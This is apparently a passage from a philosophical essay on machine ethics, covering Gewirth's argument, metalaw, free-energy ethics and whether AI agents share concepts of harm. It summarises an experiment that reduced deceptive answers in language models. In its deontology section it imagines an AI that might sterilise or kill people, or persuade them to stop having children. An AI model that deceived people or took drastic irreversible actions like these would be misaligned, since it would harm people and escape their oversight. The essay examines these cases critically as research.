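This answer works well when we know what else the agent would do. It is harder to apply to a neural network, whose output Hooker and Kim describe as a cause of behaviour rather than a reason for it. The designer would have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network. An AI might also really have strange, narrow dispositions. If a purchasing agent would pad its order only when the order number ended in 7391, that condition might belong in a true description of its reasons. The queue would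 still work with cheating this rare.

If the agent added the condition to pass the test, its real reason is more general and the plan fails. Someone has to work out what the real reason is, and Hooker and Kim leave the job of identifying an agent's action plans to human programmers. Their method therefore removes moral intuition from the calculation but still needs human judgment about the inputs. Two AI systems judging each other would face the same difficulty, with less idea of what a normal reason looks like.

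### Gewirth's argument

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive ethics from something even more basic, the fact that an agent acts at all. Gewirth's argument, published in 1978, has the agent reason about itself:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least for me.
3. I need freedom and wellbeing to pursue any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and wellbeing as necessary goods.
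5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant it to every such agent.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires an agent to respect the freedom and wellbeing of those its actions affect, as well as its own. An agent that denies the principle contradicts itself, whatever its purposes and however it feels about others.

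Critics most often attack the move from step 4 to step 5. A purchasing agent may need the last batch of chips, but it doesn't follow that its rival ought to let it have them. An egoist could say, "I need my freedom and I will fight for it, but you have no duty to respect it." The egoist never claims a right, so there is no right to extend to others in step 6.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The conclusion followed, but to fill the gap they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. One is that if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and possible, then it ought to come about. Another is that if something ought to be so, it also ought to be possible.

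The inference that critics object to depends mostly on the first of these premises. In the formal logic, "ought" doesn't specify who has the obligation, so something I ought to pursue for my own purposes can become something that others ought not to prevent. An egoist who rejected step 5 would reject this premise for the same reason. The proof is valid, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they aim only to show that a computer can reason with Gewirth's theory, not to defend it.

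### Binding AI with a proof

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using Gewirth's principle to restrain artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human levels of autonomy and reasoning. Kornai hoped for a theorem that would bind AIs to ethics whatever they wanted, just as no AI, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass. The theorem would forbid AIs to wipe out humanity, but it wouldn't make them kind or settle what they should do in every situation.

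The comparison with geometry is flawed because an AI may succeed in enslaving someone, whereas it can't succeed in squaring the circle. The theorem shows only that an AI that tries to enslave someone has contradicted itself. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is fairly mild and that people live with it all the time, for instance when they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. Kornai hopes that more rational AIs would restrain less rational ones, which works only if the rational ones are also strong enough.

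The AI would also have to recognise humans as agents with purposes. People have often excused cruelty by declaring their victims subhuman, and an AI could decide that we are too simple to count as agents. Kornai points out that humans seem to have built-in mechanisms for recognising agents, including mirror neurons, which respond both when we act and when we see others act. An AI might have no such mechanisms. Kornai suggests building a way to detect agents into AIs and making the AIs value it highly, or trying to prove that a rational agent must treat anything that seems to have purposes as if it did. So even a purely logical ethics needs some way to detect agents, as empathy does in humans.

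*Safety without alignment* (2023) renewed the proposal after the computer-checked proof appeared. It treats that proof as a clear path towards AIs with morals, but describes much of its own programme as a research plan.

### Hume, psychopathy and autism

David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so he would not have expected these proofs to change how an agent acts. He thought that we approve of kindness and condemn cruelty because we share other people's feelings through sympathy. On this view, proving that a plan is inconsistent will stop an agent only if the agent already cares about consistency.

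Research on psychopathy seems to support Hume. People with psychopathy tend to feel little distress at others' suffering, although many are good at reading and manipulating people. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair asked men in British secure hospitals about moral wrongs, such as one child hitting another, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think that talking in class would be acceptable if a teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. The men with psychopathy distinguished much less between the two and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Blair suggested that children normally learn this distinction because seeing others' distress upsets them.

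The result is less clear than it seems because the men treated both kinds of act as wrong even with permission, perhaps to show the staff how reformed they were. In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced this motive by telling prisoners how many of the acts were only breaches of convention. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores then didn't predict how well they told the two kinds apart. This suggests that someone without much affective empathy can still know right from wrong, but may lack the motive to act on that knowledge.

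The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autism counts against Hume's view that morality depends on sympathy. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are feeling, yet are conscientious and care deeply about fairness. Some use rules and explicit reasoning to work out what other people pick up without effort. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, a view closer to Kant's, and that people with psychopathy lack this concern.

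Kennett's argument shows that people can be moral without being good at reading others. It is weaker evidence that they can be moral without being moved by others' feelings, because autistic people often respond strongly to someone's distress once they know about it. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton has argued that the difficulty is mutual, since non-autistic people are bad at reading autistic people too. If so, when an AI misunderstands a person or another AI, the cause may be how different the two are rather than a deficit in the AI's empathy.

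Human cases can't settle the question for machines. A person with little affective empathy still has human fears, loyalties and ambitions, while an AI's motives depend on its training. A developer could program an AI to reject any plan that fails Hooker and Kim's test, and it would do so even if those plans didn't bother it. Hume might reply that the program had given the AI something like a desire to be consistent. That seems right, but such a desire doesn't have to be a feeling.

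### Unspoken rules

Even a well-motivated AI has to judge cases that its rules don't cover. *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) describes an agent that would learn ethics from examples of good responses to situations. It would look for the weakest rule that accounts for every example, meaning the one that assumes least, and apply it to new cases.

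Their agent would link words and other signs to its own experiences. When it saw someone suffering, it would recall similar experiences and infer that the person wanted the suffering to stop. They call empathy "arguably necessary" for an AI to understand and follow social norms. Their reason is that people decide by sentiment as well as logic, and often mean more than they say.

In the example of the resident who refused a pill, Hooker and Kim argue that the robot wouldn't violate her autonomy by telling the nurses. She wants to keep her refusal secret, but a wish isn't an action plan, and the robot isn't forcing her to take the pill. If the nurses would respond by confining her to the building, the robot would need her earlier consent. This rule is clear and defensible, but many people would think it matters that she asked for secrecy and that she may never confide in the robot again. An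 agent with some idea of what it is like to be old and constantly supervised might notice this without a rule.

Hooker and Kim would answer that such intuitions are unreliable, even among professional ethicists. That is a fair reason not to treat a feeling as the final verdict, but a weaker reason against using feelings to find considerations that a formal test can then examine.

Bennett and Maruyama write that their kind of empathy also works only between agents with similar drives and comparable past experiences, because each interprets the other's behaviour through its own goals. An AI with human-like drives might assume that another AI dreads being switched off, when the other AI doesn't care. Bennett and Maruyama suggest that an AI without human-like drives could still learn to associate our reactions with their causes, which is closer to cognitive empathy and may be enough for many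 purposes.

The agent learns what most people in some group consider ethical. Kim and colleagues object to this approach because people's approval of something doesn't make it right. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racism. Two empathetic AIs that learned from different groups could also end up with different ethics.

### Care as a safeguard

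Some AI researchers want to build care into AI systems more directly. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that AI systems need something like maternal instincts. He argued that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, but he didn't know how to build such an instinct. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded by proposing two built-in guardrails, empathy and submission to humans. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

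An experiment by Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) suggests what a technical version might look like. Drawing on research on empathy in the brain, they trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing text about themselves and text about others. One small model then gave deceptive answers in 17% of cases, down from 74%. But in the test scenario, the honest answer told a would-be burglar which room held the valuable object, so the drop in deception doesn't show that the training made the model care about the right person.

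Parental care also has a drawback when there are many AIs. Parents favour their own children, sometimes ruthlessly. If each of the two purchasing agents loved its firm as a mother loves her baby, they would probably fight harder over the chips. An AI that cared about everyone would avoid this, but it would need a way to weigh one person's needs against another's, which care alone doesn't provide.

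### Empathy between agents

*Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) describes agents that have access to one another's utility functions and look for an action acceptable to all of them. This design combines cognitive empathy with a rule for taking others into account, which shows that an agent may need more than empathy.

In one example, vehicles A and B reach a narrow stretch of road that only one can enter at a time. A needs 20 units of time to get through and B needs 10. If A goes first, B waits 20, and if B goes first, A waits 10. Each vehicle scores 1 if it doesn't wait, 0.9 if it waits 10 and 0.8 if it waits 20. A and B multiply their scores, which gives 0.8 if A goes first and 0.9 if B does, so A waits.

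This works because both vehicles score a delay the same way. Kampik and colleagues note that different agents' utilities aren't comparable by themselves, so they add a shared value system that turns consequences into numbers. Suppose instead that A's owner hates waiting, and A scores a delay of 10 as 0.7. The products are then 0.8 if A goes first and 0.7 if B does, so B should wait. If B keeps using the original scale, both vehicles still expect to go first, even though each models the other perfectly.

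Even with a common scale, knowing the other agent's preferences isn't enough. In the simplest version of the program, each vehicle looks for the acceptable outcome that is best for itself without considering that the other will do the same, so both drive and they crash. Kampik and colleagues fix this with a better procedure, but their examples assume that every agent is of the same empathic type. These agents therefore already share a scale of values and a way of deciding, but agents from rival developers might not.

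### When moral rules aren't safe

An AI built without empathy might still endanger people even if it reliably follows a respectable set of moral rules. Many philosophers favour *deontology*, theories that judge actions mainly by duties rather than by whether they have the best overall results. Deontology usually includes strong rules against causing harm. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that these rules could be dangerous in an AI, even though they make deontology look like a good choice.

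Moderate deontologists allow some harm for the sake of a large enough benefit, but count harm much more heavily than benefit. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pleasure and pain. Suppose a life contains 40 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and pain counts five times as much. The pain then outweighs the pleasure by 50 to 40, so it would be wrong to have the child. Some philosophers accept this sort of conclusion, and a few think humanity should gradually die out.

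An AI that reasoned this way might only refuse to run a fertility clinic. But some deontologists think an agent should break a rule now if that is the only way to avoid breaking it many more times later. If the AI expected people to use it to help create trillions of new lives, it might decide to sterilise or kill us first. An AI that ruled out force could still try to persuade us to stop having children, and a superhumanly persuasive one might succeed.

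Other versions of deontology don't clearly avoid the problem. If it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent, having children may be wrong because nobody can consent to being born. And if the number of people affected doesn't matter morally, the extinction of humanity may count as no worse than a single death.

Hooker and Kim's rule against interfering with people's plans should block mass sterilisation, since many people plan to have children. But they make an exception for coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour. An AI that concluded that having children was unethical might claim this exception. Two AIs that disagreed about which plans are ethical could also use the exception to justify coercing each other.

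An absolute ban on serious harm, the obvious fix, is hard to apply because, as D'Alessandro points out, almost every action carries some small risk of such harm. Banning any risk would paralyse the AI, while banning only risks above a threshold would require someone to choose the threshold. Even then, the ban alone wouldn't tell the AI to prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction if it had to cause one or the other. Counting pain only twice as heavily as pleasure would make the life in the example acceptable, at 40 against 20. But the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles one that simply aims for the best results.

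Affective empathy wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from favouring extinction, since an AI that couldn't bear suffering might also want a world with nobody left to suffer. D'Alessandro thinks most people would take it as strong evidence against their favourite moral theory if the theory recommended extinction. Common sense, doubt and social pressure hold them back, and an AI may have none of these. Its developers could require it to stop and consult people whenever its reasoning led to something drastic and irreversible, though they would have to specify what counts as drastic.

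## Ethics without shared meanings

D'Alessandro's imagined AI, which sterilises people, agrees with them that harm is bad but weighs it differently. Two AI systems could disagree even before they weigh harm, because they mean different things by the word. Suppose an AI firm rents machines from a rival, and the two firms' AIs promise not to harm each other's software. The owner's AI counts deleting a program as harm, but not pausing one, because a paused program can be restarted. The renter's AI runs weather forecasts, which are worthless if they come late, so it counts pausing as harm too. When power runs short, the owner's AI pauses the forecasts. It has kept the promise as it understands it, but the renter's AI thinks the promise has been broken.

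A rule such as "do not harm" binds two agents alike only if they count the same things as harm. If they don't, they share the word but not the concept. An English speaker and a Hungarian speaker looking at a dog, by contrast, have the same concept but use different words for it. Roughly, agents share a concept if they sort cases the same way, including cases they haven't met before. They have *shared semantics* if they use the same terms or concepts for the same things in the world.

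Agents can also share only expectations. The landlord's AI might learn that pausing forecasts makes the tenant cancel its rental, and so stop pausing them, without knowing whether the tenant regards a pause as harm, theft or bad luck. An agent that learns norms only from sanctions is in much the same position.

### Promises that outsiders can check

In the 1990s, programmers designed languages to let software agents from different companies exchange messages. Every message had a standard type, such as telling or requesting. France Télécom's language, Arcol, defined these types by the sender's state of mind. An agent could tell another agent that it was raining only if it believed this and believed that the other agent didn't.

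In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can check what the agent believes. Most programs contain no list of beliefs to inspect, and two programs with the same list may act differently. If an agent sends a false message, its designer can always claim that the agent believed it. Arcol's definition also ruled out some ordinary business. A seller's agent couldn't close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price, because it believed the buyer already knew the price.

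Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. Someone who bids at an auction owes the price if they win, whatever they privately intended. A purchase order for chips might work like this:

| Event in the shared log | Seller's commitment | Buyer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday:** seller offers 1,000 chips at $4 each, until noon on Wednesday | Deliver by Friday if the buyer accepts in time | None |
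| **Tuesday:** buyer accepts | Deliver by Friday | Pay $4,000 within ten days of full delivery |
| **Friday:** scanner at the buyer's dock counts 900 chips | Broken | Payment not yet due |

Anyone with the log can see that the seller broke its commitment, without knowing what either agent believed or whether it has beliefs at all. The parties can also agree beforehand on how to cancel, for instance by paying a fee before Thursday.

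The buyer and seller still need to agree on what counts as a chip. If 50 of the chips are faulty, they may disagree about whether those 50 were delivered. They could add a test that each chip has to pass, which replaces part of a shared concept with a shared measurement. The landlord and tenant could do the same by replacing "do not harm" with "do not pause a rented program for more than a minute". This only covers harms somebody has thought of, so the landlord's AI could still run the forecasts at a tenth of their normal speed.

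### Signals and ownership without concepts

Measurements have to start from a common code, which agents may be able to create without understanding each other. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used *signalling games* to explain how. One example is the plan to hang one lantern in a Boston church if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, though the reverse would have worked as well.

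Suppose one warehouse robot can see round a corner and another can't. The first has a red lamp and a blue lamp, and the second has to decide whether to drive on or wait. Both score 1 if the second robot drives when the aisle is clear or waits when it is blocked, and 0 otherwise. There are two equilibria in which they always succeed, one where red goes with "blocked" and one where blue does. The lamps mean nothing until the robots settle on one of these equilibria, and then their meaning is how the robots use them. This works even if the first robot represents the blockage as a shape and the second as a loss of battery power.

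Robots can reach such a code by simple trial and error, but they can also get stuck. If the aisle is clear nine times out of ten, the second robot can ignore the first robot's lamps, always drive, and be right 90% of the time. The first robot then gains nothing by using the lamps carefully, and while it uses them carelessly, the second has no reason to look.

The robots also have the same goal. If the first robot's goal were to keep the aisle to itself, it would signal "blocked" every time, and the second would learn to ignore the signal. Signals between rivals stay informative only if the rivals' interests overlap enough or lying leaves the liar worse off.

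Even rivals can follow a convention that doesn't require them to talk. The biologist John Maynard Smith asked why animals often give up a territory or a mate without a serious fight. In his model, two animals contest something worth 4 to each of them. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning it or suffering an injury that costs 10, so each expects (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. If both yield, they share it. A third strategy, which Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", is to fight if you got there first and yield if you didn't. If each animal is the owner half the time, the average payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

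| | Against "always fight" | Against "always yield" | Against "owner keeps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always fight** | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Always yield** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Owner keeps** | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

Once everyone follows "owner keeps", an animal that switches to fighting gets 0.5 instead of 2, and one that always yields gets 1. In 1978 Nick Davies reported that speckled wood butterflies seemed to follow this rule when competing for patches of sunlight, though later researchers suggested that owners win because the sun has warmed them up.

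Two warehouse robots could follow the same rule at a charging point without needing a concept of property. Each only has to detect which one arrived first and predict that the other will act on that. If each registers itself as the first to arrive, they fight. The convention is also arbitrary, since a rule that the newcomer always takes over would be just as stable in the model.

The "owner keeps" convention fails when the prize outweighs the harm of an injury. If the prize is worth 12, an animal that always fights averages 6.5 against owners who defend what they have, while one that follows the convention averages 6. An agent so strong that it risks little in a fight has the same reason to ignore the convention. Because the convention protects whoever got there first, it also does nothing for latecomers, such as a town that asks for electricity after two data centres have claimed it all.

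### Rules for unknown minds

These conventions grow out of repeated contact, but the first meeting may be the dangerous one. Andrew Haley, a lawyer for the American Rocket Society, worried about this with extraterrestrials, and at a congress in Rome in 1956 he proposed *metalaw*, a law for all intelligent beings. He thought the Golden Rule was inadequate because treating a very different creature as we would like to be treated might kill it. *The Legal Rights of Extraterrestrials* (Freitas, 1977) gives Haley's replacement as "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them."

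Following that rule requires knowing what the others want. *Making Outer Space Legal* (2025), a history of the idea, notes that Haley saw this and wrote that humanity had to solve "certain problems of semantics" before travelling beyond the solar system. Explorers were to land only after the inhabitants had invited them and only if they were sure that landing would injure neither side. He thought it would be better to destroy humanity than to violate these two conditions.

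AI systems have an advantage here because they can ask each other what they want. But the answer may not mean much if a developer can build an agent to want anything. Under Haley's rule, a firm could get more chips by building an agent that wanted them desperately.

Haley's rule also gives odd results when both sides follow it. The two purchasing agents both want the last batch of chips, so each must offer it to the other, and neither may insist on having it. Bohlander argues in *Metalaw* that the two sides' duties cancel out unless both happen to want the same treatment. In an example he adapts, aliens who have won a war with human help expect the humans to join them in enslaving and eating the losers. Under the rule, the humans should join in, but the aliens should respect the humans' wish not to.

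In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan developed metalaw in more detail. Fasan assumed only that the other beings were alive, physical, detectable and intelligent, and that they had a will to live. Fasan derived eleven rules, in order of importance, from these assumptions together with Haley's rule and Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. The first two are that nobody may demand the impossible and that no race has to obey a rule if obeying it would amount to suicide. Later rules grant all intelligent races equal rights, self-determination and living space, and require them to avoid harm, repair damage and keep treaties. Under these rules, helping others is an ethical principle but not a legal duty.

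These rules deal with the worst results of Haley's rule, but the fifth forbids "any act which causes harm to another race", which brings back the word "harm". Bohlander adds that there is no judge to settle disputes over what the rules mean. A race that combined its right of self-defence with the rule that survival comes before another race's development might even claim the right to exterminate the other race.

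Some of this is still useful to agents that don't understand each other. "Keep out until invited" requires much less knowledge than "do what they want". The first rule is close to respecting boundaries, and has the same weakness when agents already share a power grid.

### Reducing everyone's surprise

Freitas later tried to rebuild metalaw without Kant. In *Xenology*, he objects that Kant's principle can't govern beings with very different kinds of awareness, and starts instead from entropy, a measure of disorder. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) take a similar approach to AI in *NAEL*. Their Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic replaces human moral terms with free energy, a quantity from *active inference*, which is a theory of how brains and other systems perceive and act.

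According to this theory, an agent constantly predicts what it will observe and acts to keep its predictions and observations close. Let *o* be an observation and *s* a state of the world that the agent can't see directly. The agent has a model *P* of how states and observations go together, and a current belief *Q* about the state. Its free energy is

*F*(*o*) = E<sub>*Q*</sub>[log *Q*(*s*) − log *P*(*o*, *s*)],

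where E<sub>*Q*</sub> is the average over the states it thinks possible. If its belief fits the evidence as well as its model allows, this equals −log *P*(*o*), the surprise of the observation. With logarithms to base 2, something the agent thought had a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and something with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits.

An ordinary active-inference agent picks the action that it expects to minimise its own free energy. A NAEL agent adds up the expected free energy of all *N* agents, plus a term for uncertainty in the environment:

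*G*<sub>global</sub> = Σ E<sub>*Q*<sub>*i*</sub></sub>[*F*<sub>*i*</sub>] + *F*<sub>env</sub>.

Before it chooses an action, it checks the options with three kinds of logic. One deals with obligations and permissions, another with how things look from other agents' standpoints, and the last with uncertain beliefs, dividing each into amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1.

Lerma and Peñaloza illustrate this with a drought in the Arid Valley, where an AI shares out water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. One plan gives 70% to the first community, 30% to the second and nothing to the sanctuary. The other gives each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. The agent chooses the second plan if its global free energy is lower. Lerma and Peñaloza describe the example as a simulation but report no computed results, so the following numbers are invented:

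| | First community | Second community | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70 / 30 / 0** | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| **40 / 40 / 20** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

With these numbers, the sanctuary gets its water. But Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that if data about the second community are very uncertain, the agent may reduce that community's priority in proportion. If the uncertainty is 0.5, the community's numbers shrink to 3 and 1.5. The totals are then 8 and 8.5, so the first plan wins, and the second community gets 30% of the water instead of 40% because its meters are broken. This is a serious flaw, since poor and remote places are often the hardest to measure. A cautious agent might give such a community more water until it knew more.

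Comparing one party's utility with another's remains difficult with free energy, even though bits are the same for everyone, because surprise adds up across independent observations. A community with ten independent meters, each equally likely to read high or low, has 10 bits of surprise, while a community with one such meter has 1. Similarly, a firm that runs a thousand copies of its AI might get a thousand terms in the sum. The formula doesn't determine how many observations to count or who is an agent, so someone has to decide both.

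Low surprise also doesn't guarantee a good life. Suppose one village always gets half the water it needs, and is 99% sure of this each day. Another gets either enough or slightly more than enough, with equal probability. The first village has about 0.015 bits of surprise on a normal day and the second has 1 bit, but nobody would choose to live in the first. NAEL can avoid this result by including preferences that make thirst a departure from what the village should expect. But then the preferences, rather than the level of surprise, determine which outcomes count as good. Lerma and Peñaloza also want the agent to adjust its preferences as the drought goes on, so it might come to treat thirst as normal.

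Lerma and Peñaloza give the example of a norm that no community may go more than a day without water. Their logical layer excludes actions that violate ethical principles, but they also say the agent may choose the 40/40/20 plan even if it conflicts with short-term obligations. It is unclear which takes priority. They acknowledge that the calculations may be intractable at large scale, that the system's decisions may be hard to interpret, and that guaranteeing its safety is an open problem.

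NAEL also depends on the agent's estimates of what everyone else expects and prefers. It replaces the human vocabulary of ethics, but an agent using it still has to understand the other agents.

### What it takes to interpret another agent

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that behaviour could ever settle what another speaker means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine thought the linguist could make any of these readings fit by adjusting the translations of other words. Similarly, if an AI sent a certain signal whenever someone deleted its files, another AI could translate the signal as "harm", "change" or "less storage in use".

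Donald Davidson accepted much of this but thought there was a limit to how different two speakers could be. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues that we can't make sense of a language that wholly resists translation into ours. To recognise sounds as speech, we have to ascribe detailed beliefs and intentions to the speaker, and it is hard to see how we could do that without translating any of the words.

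*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) describes a circular problem. An interpreter can't know what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't know what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the world, and so mostly agrees with the interpreter. If someone says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the interpreter can sensibly assume that they have noticed the rabbit.

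Davidson applied the same principle to desires, as *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020) explains. This would encourage people who think coexistence needs shared values, because agents that understood each other at all would already share some. But they might not share much. We can easily understand an AI that wants only paperclips, as long as it has ordinary beliefs about wire and factories and takes sensible steps to get more paperclips. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* also argues that Davidson's account of interpretation does not establish moral realism.

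Charity is risky when the speaker is an AI, because an interpreter that assumes agreement may find it where there is none, especially in a system that learned to talk from human writing. Davidson points out that keeping the old vocabulary doesn't show that someone has kept the old concepts. If we can't interpret a system's signals at all, his argument gives us reason to doubt that they are speech, but not to doubt that the system has interests.

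### Whether capable learners find the same concepts

Quine and Davidson considered interpreters who could only watch and listen. Some AI researchers hope the world will lead capable learners to the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure its concepts translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents.

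Alice might explain what she sees in a container of gas by its temperature, which meets two conditions, at least approximately. She can work out the temperature from either of two distant parts of the gas alone (redundancy), and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one part from the details of the other (mediation). Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They prove that its value follows from any variable that Bob, another observer, could use to explain everything that connects the two parts. Since the temperature can be worked out from either part, it belongs to what connects them, so Bob's variable has to determine it.

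They also prove that no weaker condition gives this guarantee. For example, Bob might use the complete state of one part of the gas as his hidden variable. If Alice's concept couldn't be worked out from that part alone, it couldn't be worked out from Bob's variable.

Some kinds of harm may be close to natural latents. A broken leg shows up on an X-ray and in how a person walks, so very different minds might form a concept of it. Humiliation is a harder case because it may leave no second trace that would let an outsider recover it. The theorem also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts. It guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find it.

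As evidence that concepts do converge in practice, they cite the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as AI models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that a vision model placed closest to its picture and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many of these belonged to the same pairs. More capable language models matched the vision models better.

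Researchers have disputed this evidence throughout 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in the models' overall arrangement of the data largely disappeared, but the models still placed the same items near each other.

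*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) finds that even this agreement is coarse. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both match one car with another because nothing else is closer. In a larger one, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. The average overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million.

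That drop exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Shi and colleagues also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend, and conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

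*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models agree more closely with each other. Three of the four models tested clearly grouped related concepts together, but only one clearly grouped synonyms that looked different. If this pattern is general, two models could both place "harm" near "injury" and still fail to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same harm. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) likewise finds that language models agree more in how they represent a problem than in how they reason about it.

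So there is fairly good evidence that models share broad categories, and much weaker evidence that they draw the same fine distinctions. Shared broad categories may be enough for a rule against destroying another agent's files. The landlord and tenant disagreed about a finer distinction, so they would probably need to settle it explicitly.

### How much common meaning a minimal ethics needs

The landlord's and tenant's AIs could coexist peacefully without sharing a concept of harm. They would need a log that shows which programs are running, a signal for "stop", and an expectation that ignoring the signal has consequences. The landlord's AI can obey the signal without knowing why the tenant's AI sent it.

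Consent requires more mutual understanding. Suppose the landlord's AI asks to update the tenant's program, and the tenant's AI agrees because it expects a security patch. The update also makes the program run only when nobody else needs the machine. The tenant's AI agreed to a different action from the one the landlord's AI had in mind. The two AIs could reduce this risk by describing the update in terms both can test and making it easy to reverse. For an irreversible change, such as a merger of the two AIs, they would need to understand each other much better.

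A signal for "stop" also protects only those who can send it. The animals in the Arid Valley's sanctuary can't object to a plan that gives them no water, and people in a town without power may not know which AI to blame. To protect them, someone has to decide which changes in their lives count as harm and watch for them. The two AIs don't both need a rich concept of harm for this, since people could write a list of harmful changes and have the AIs follow it, but whoever writes the list needs to understand the lives it is meant to protect.
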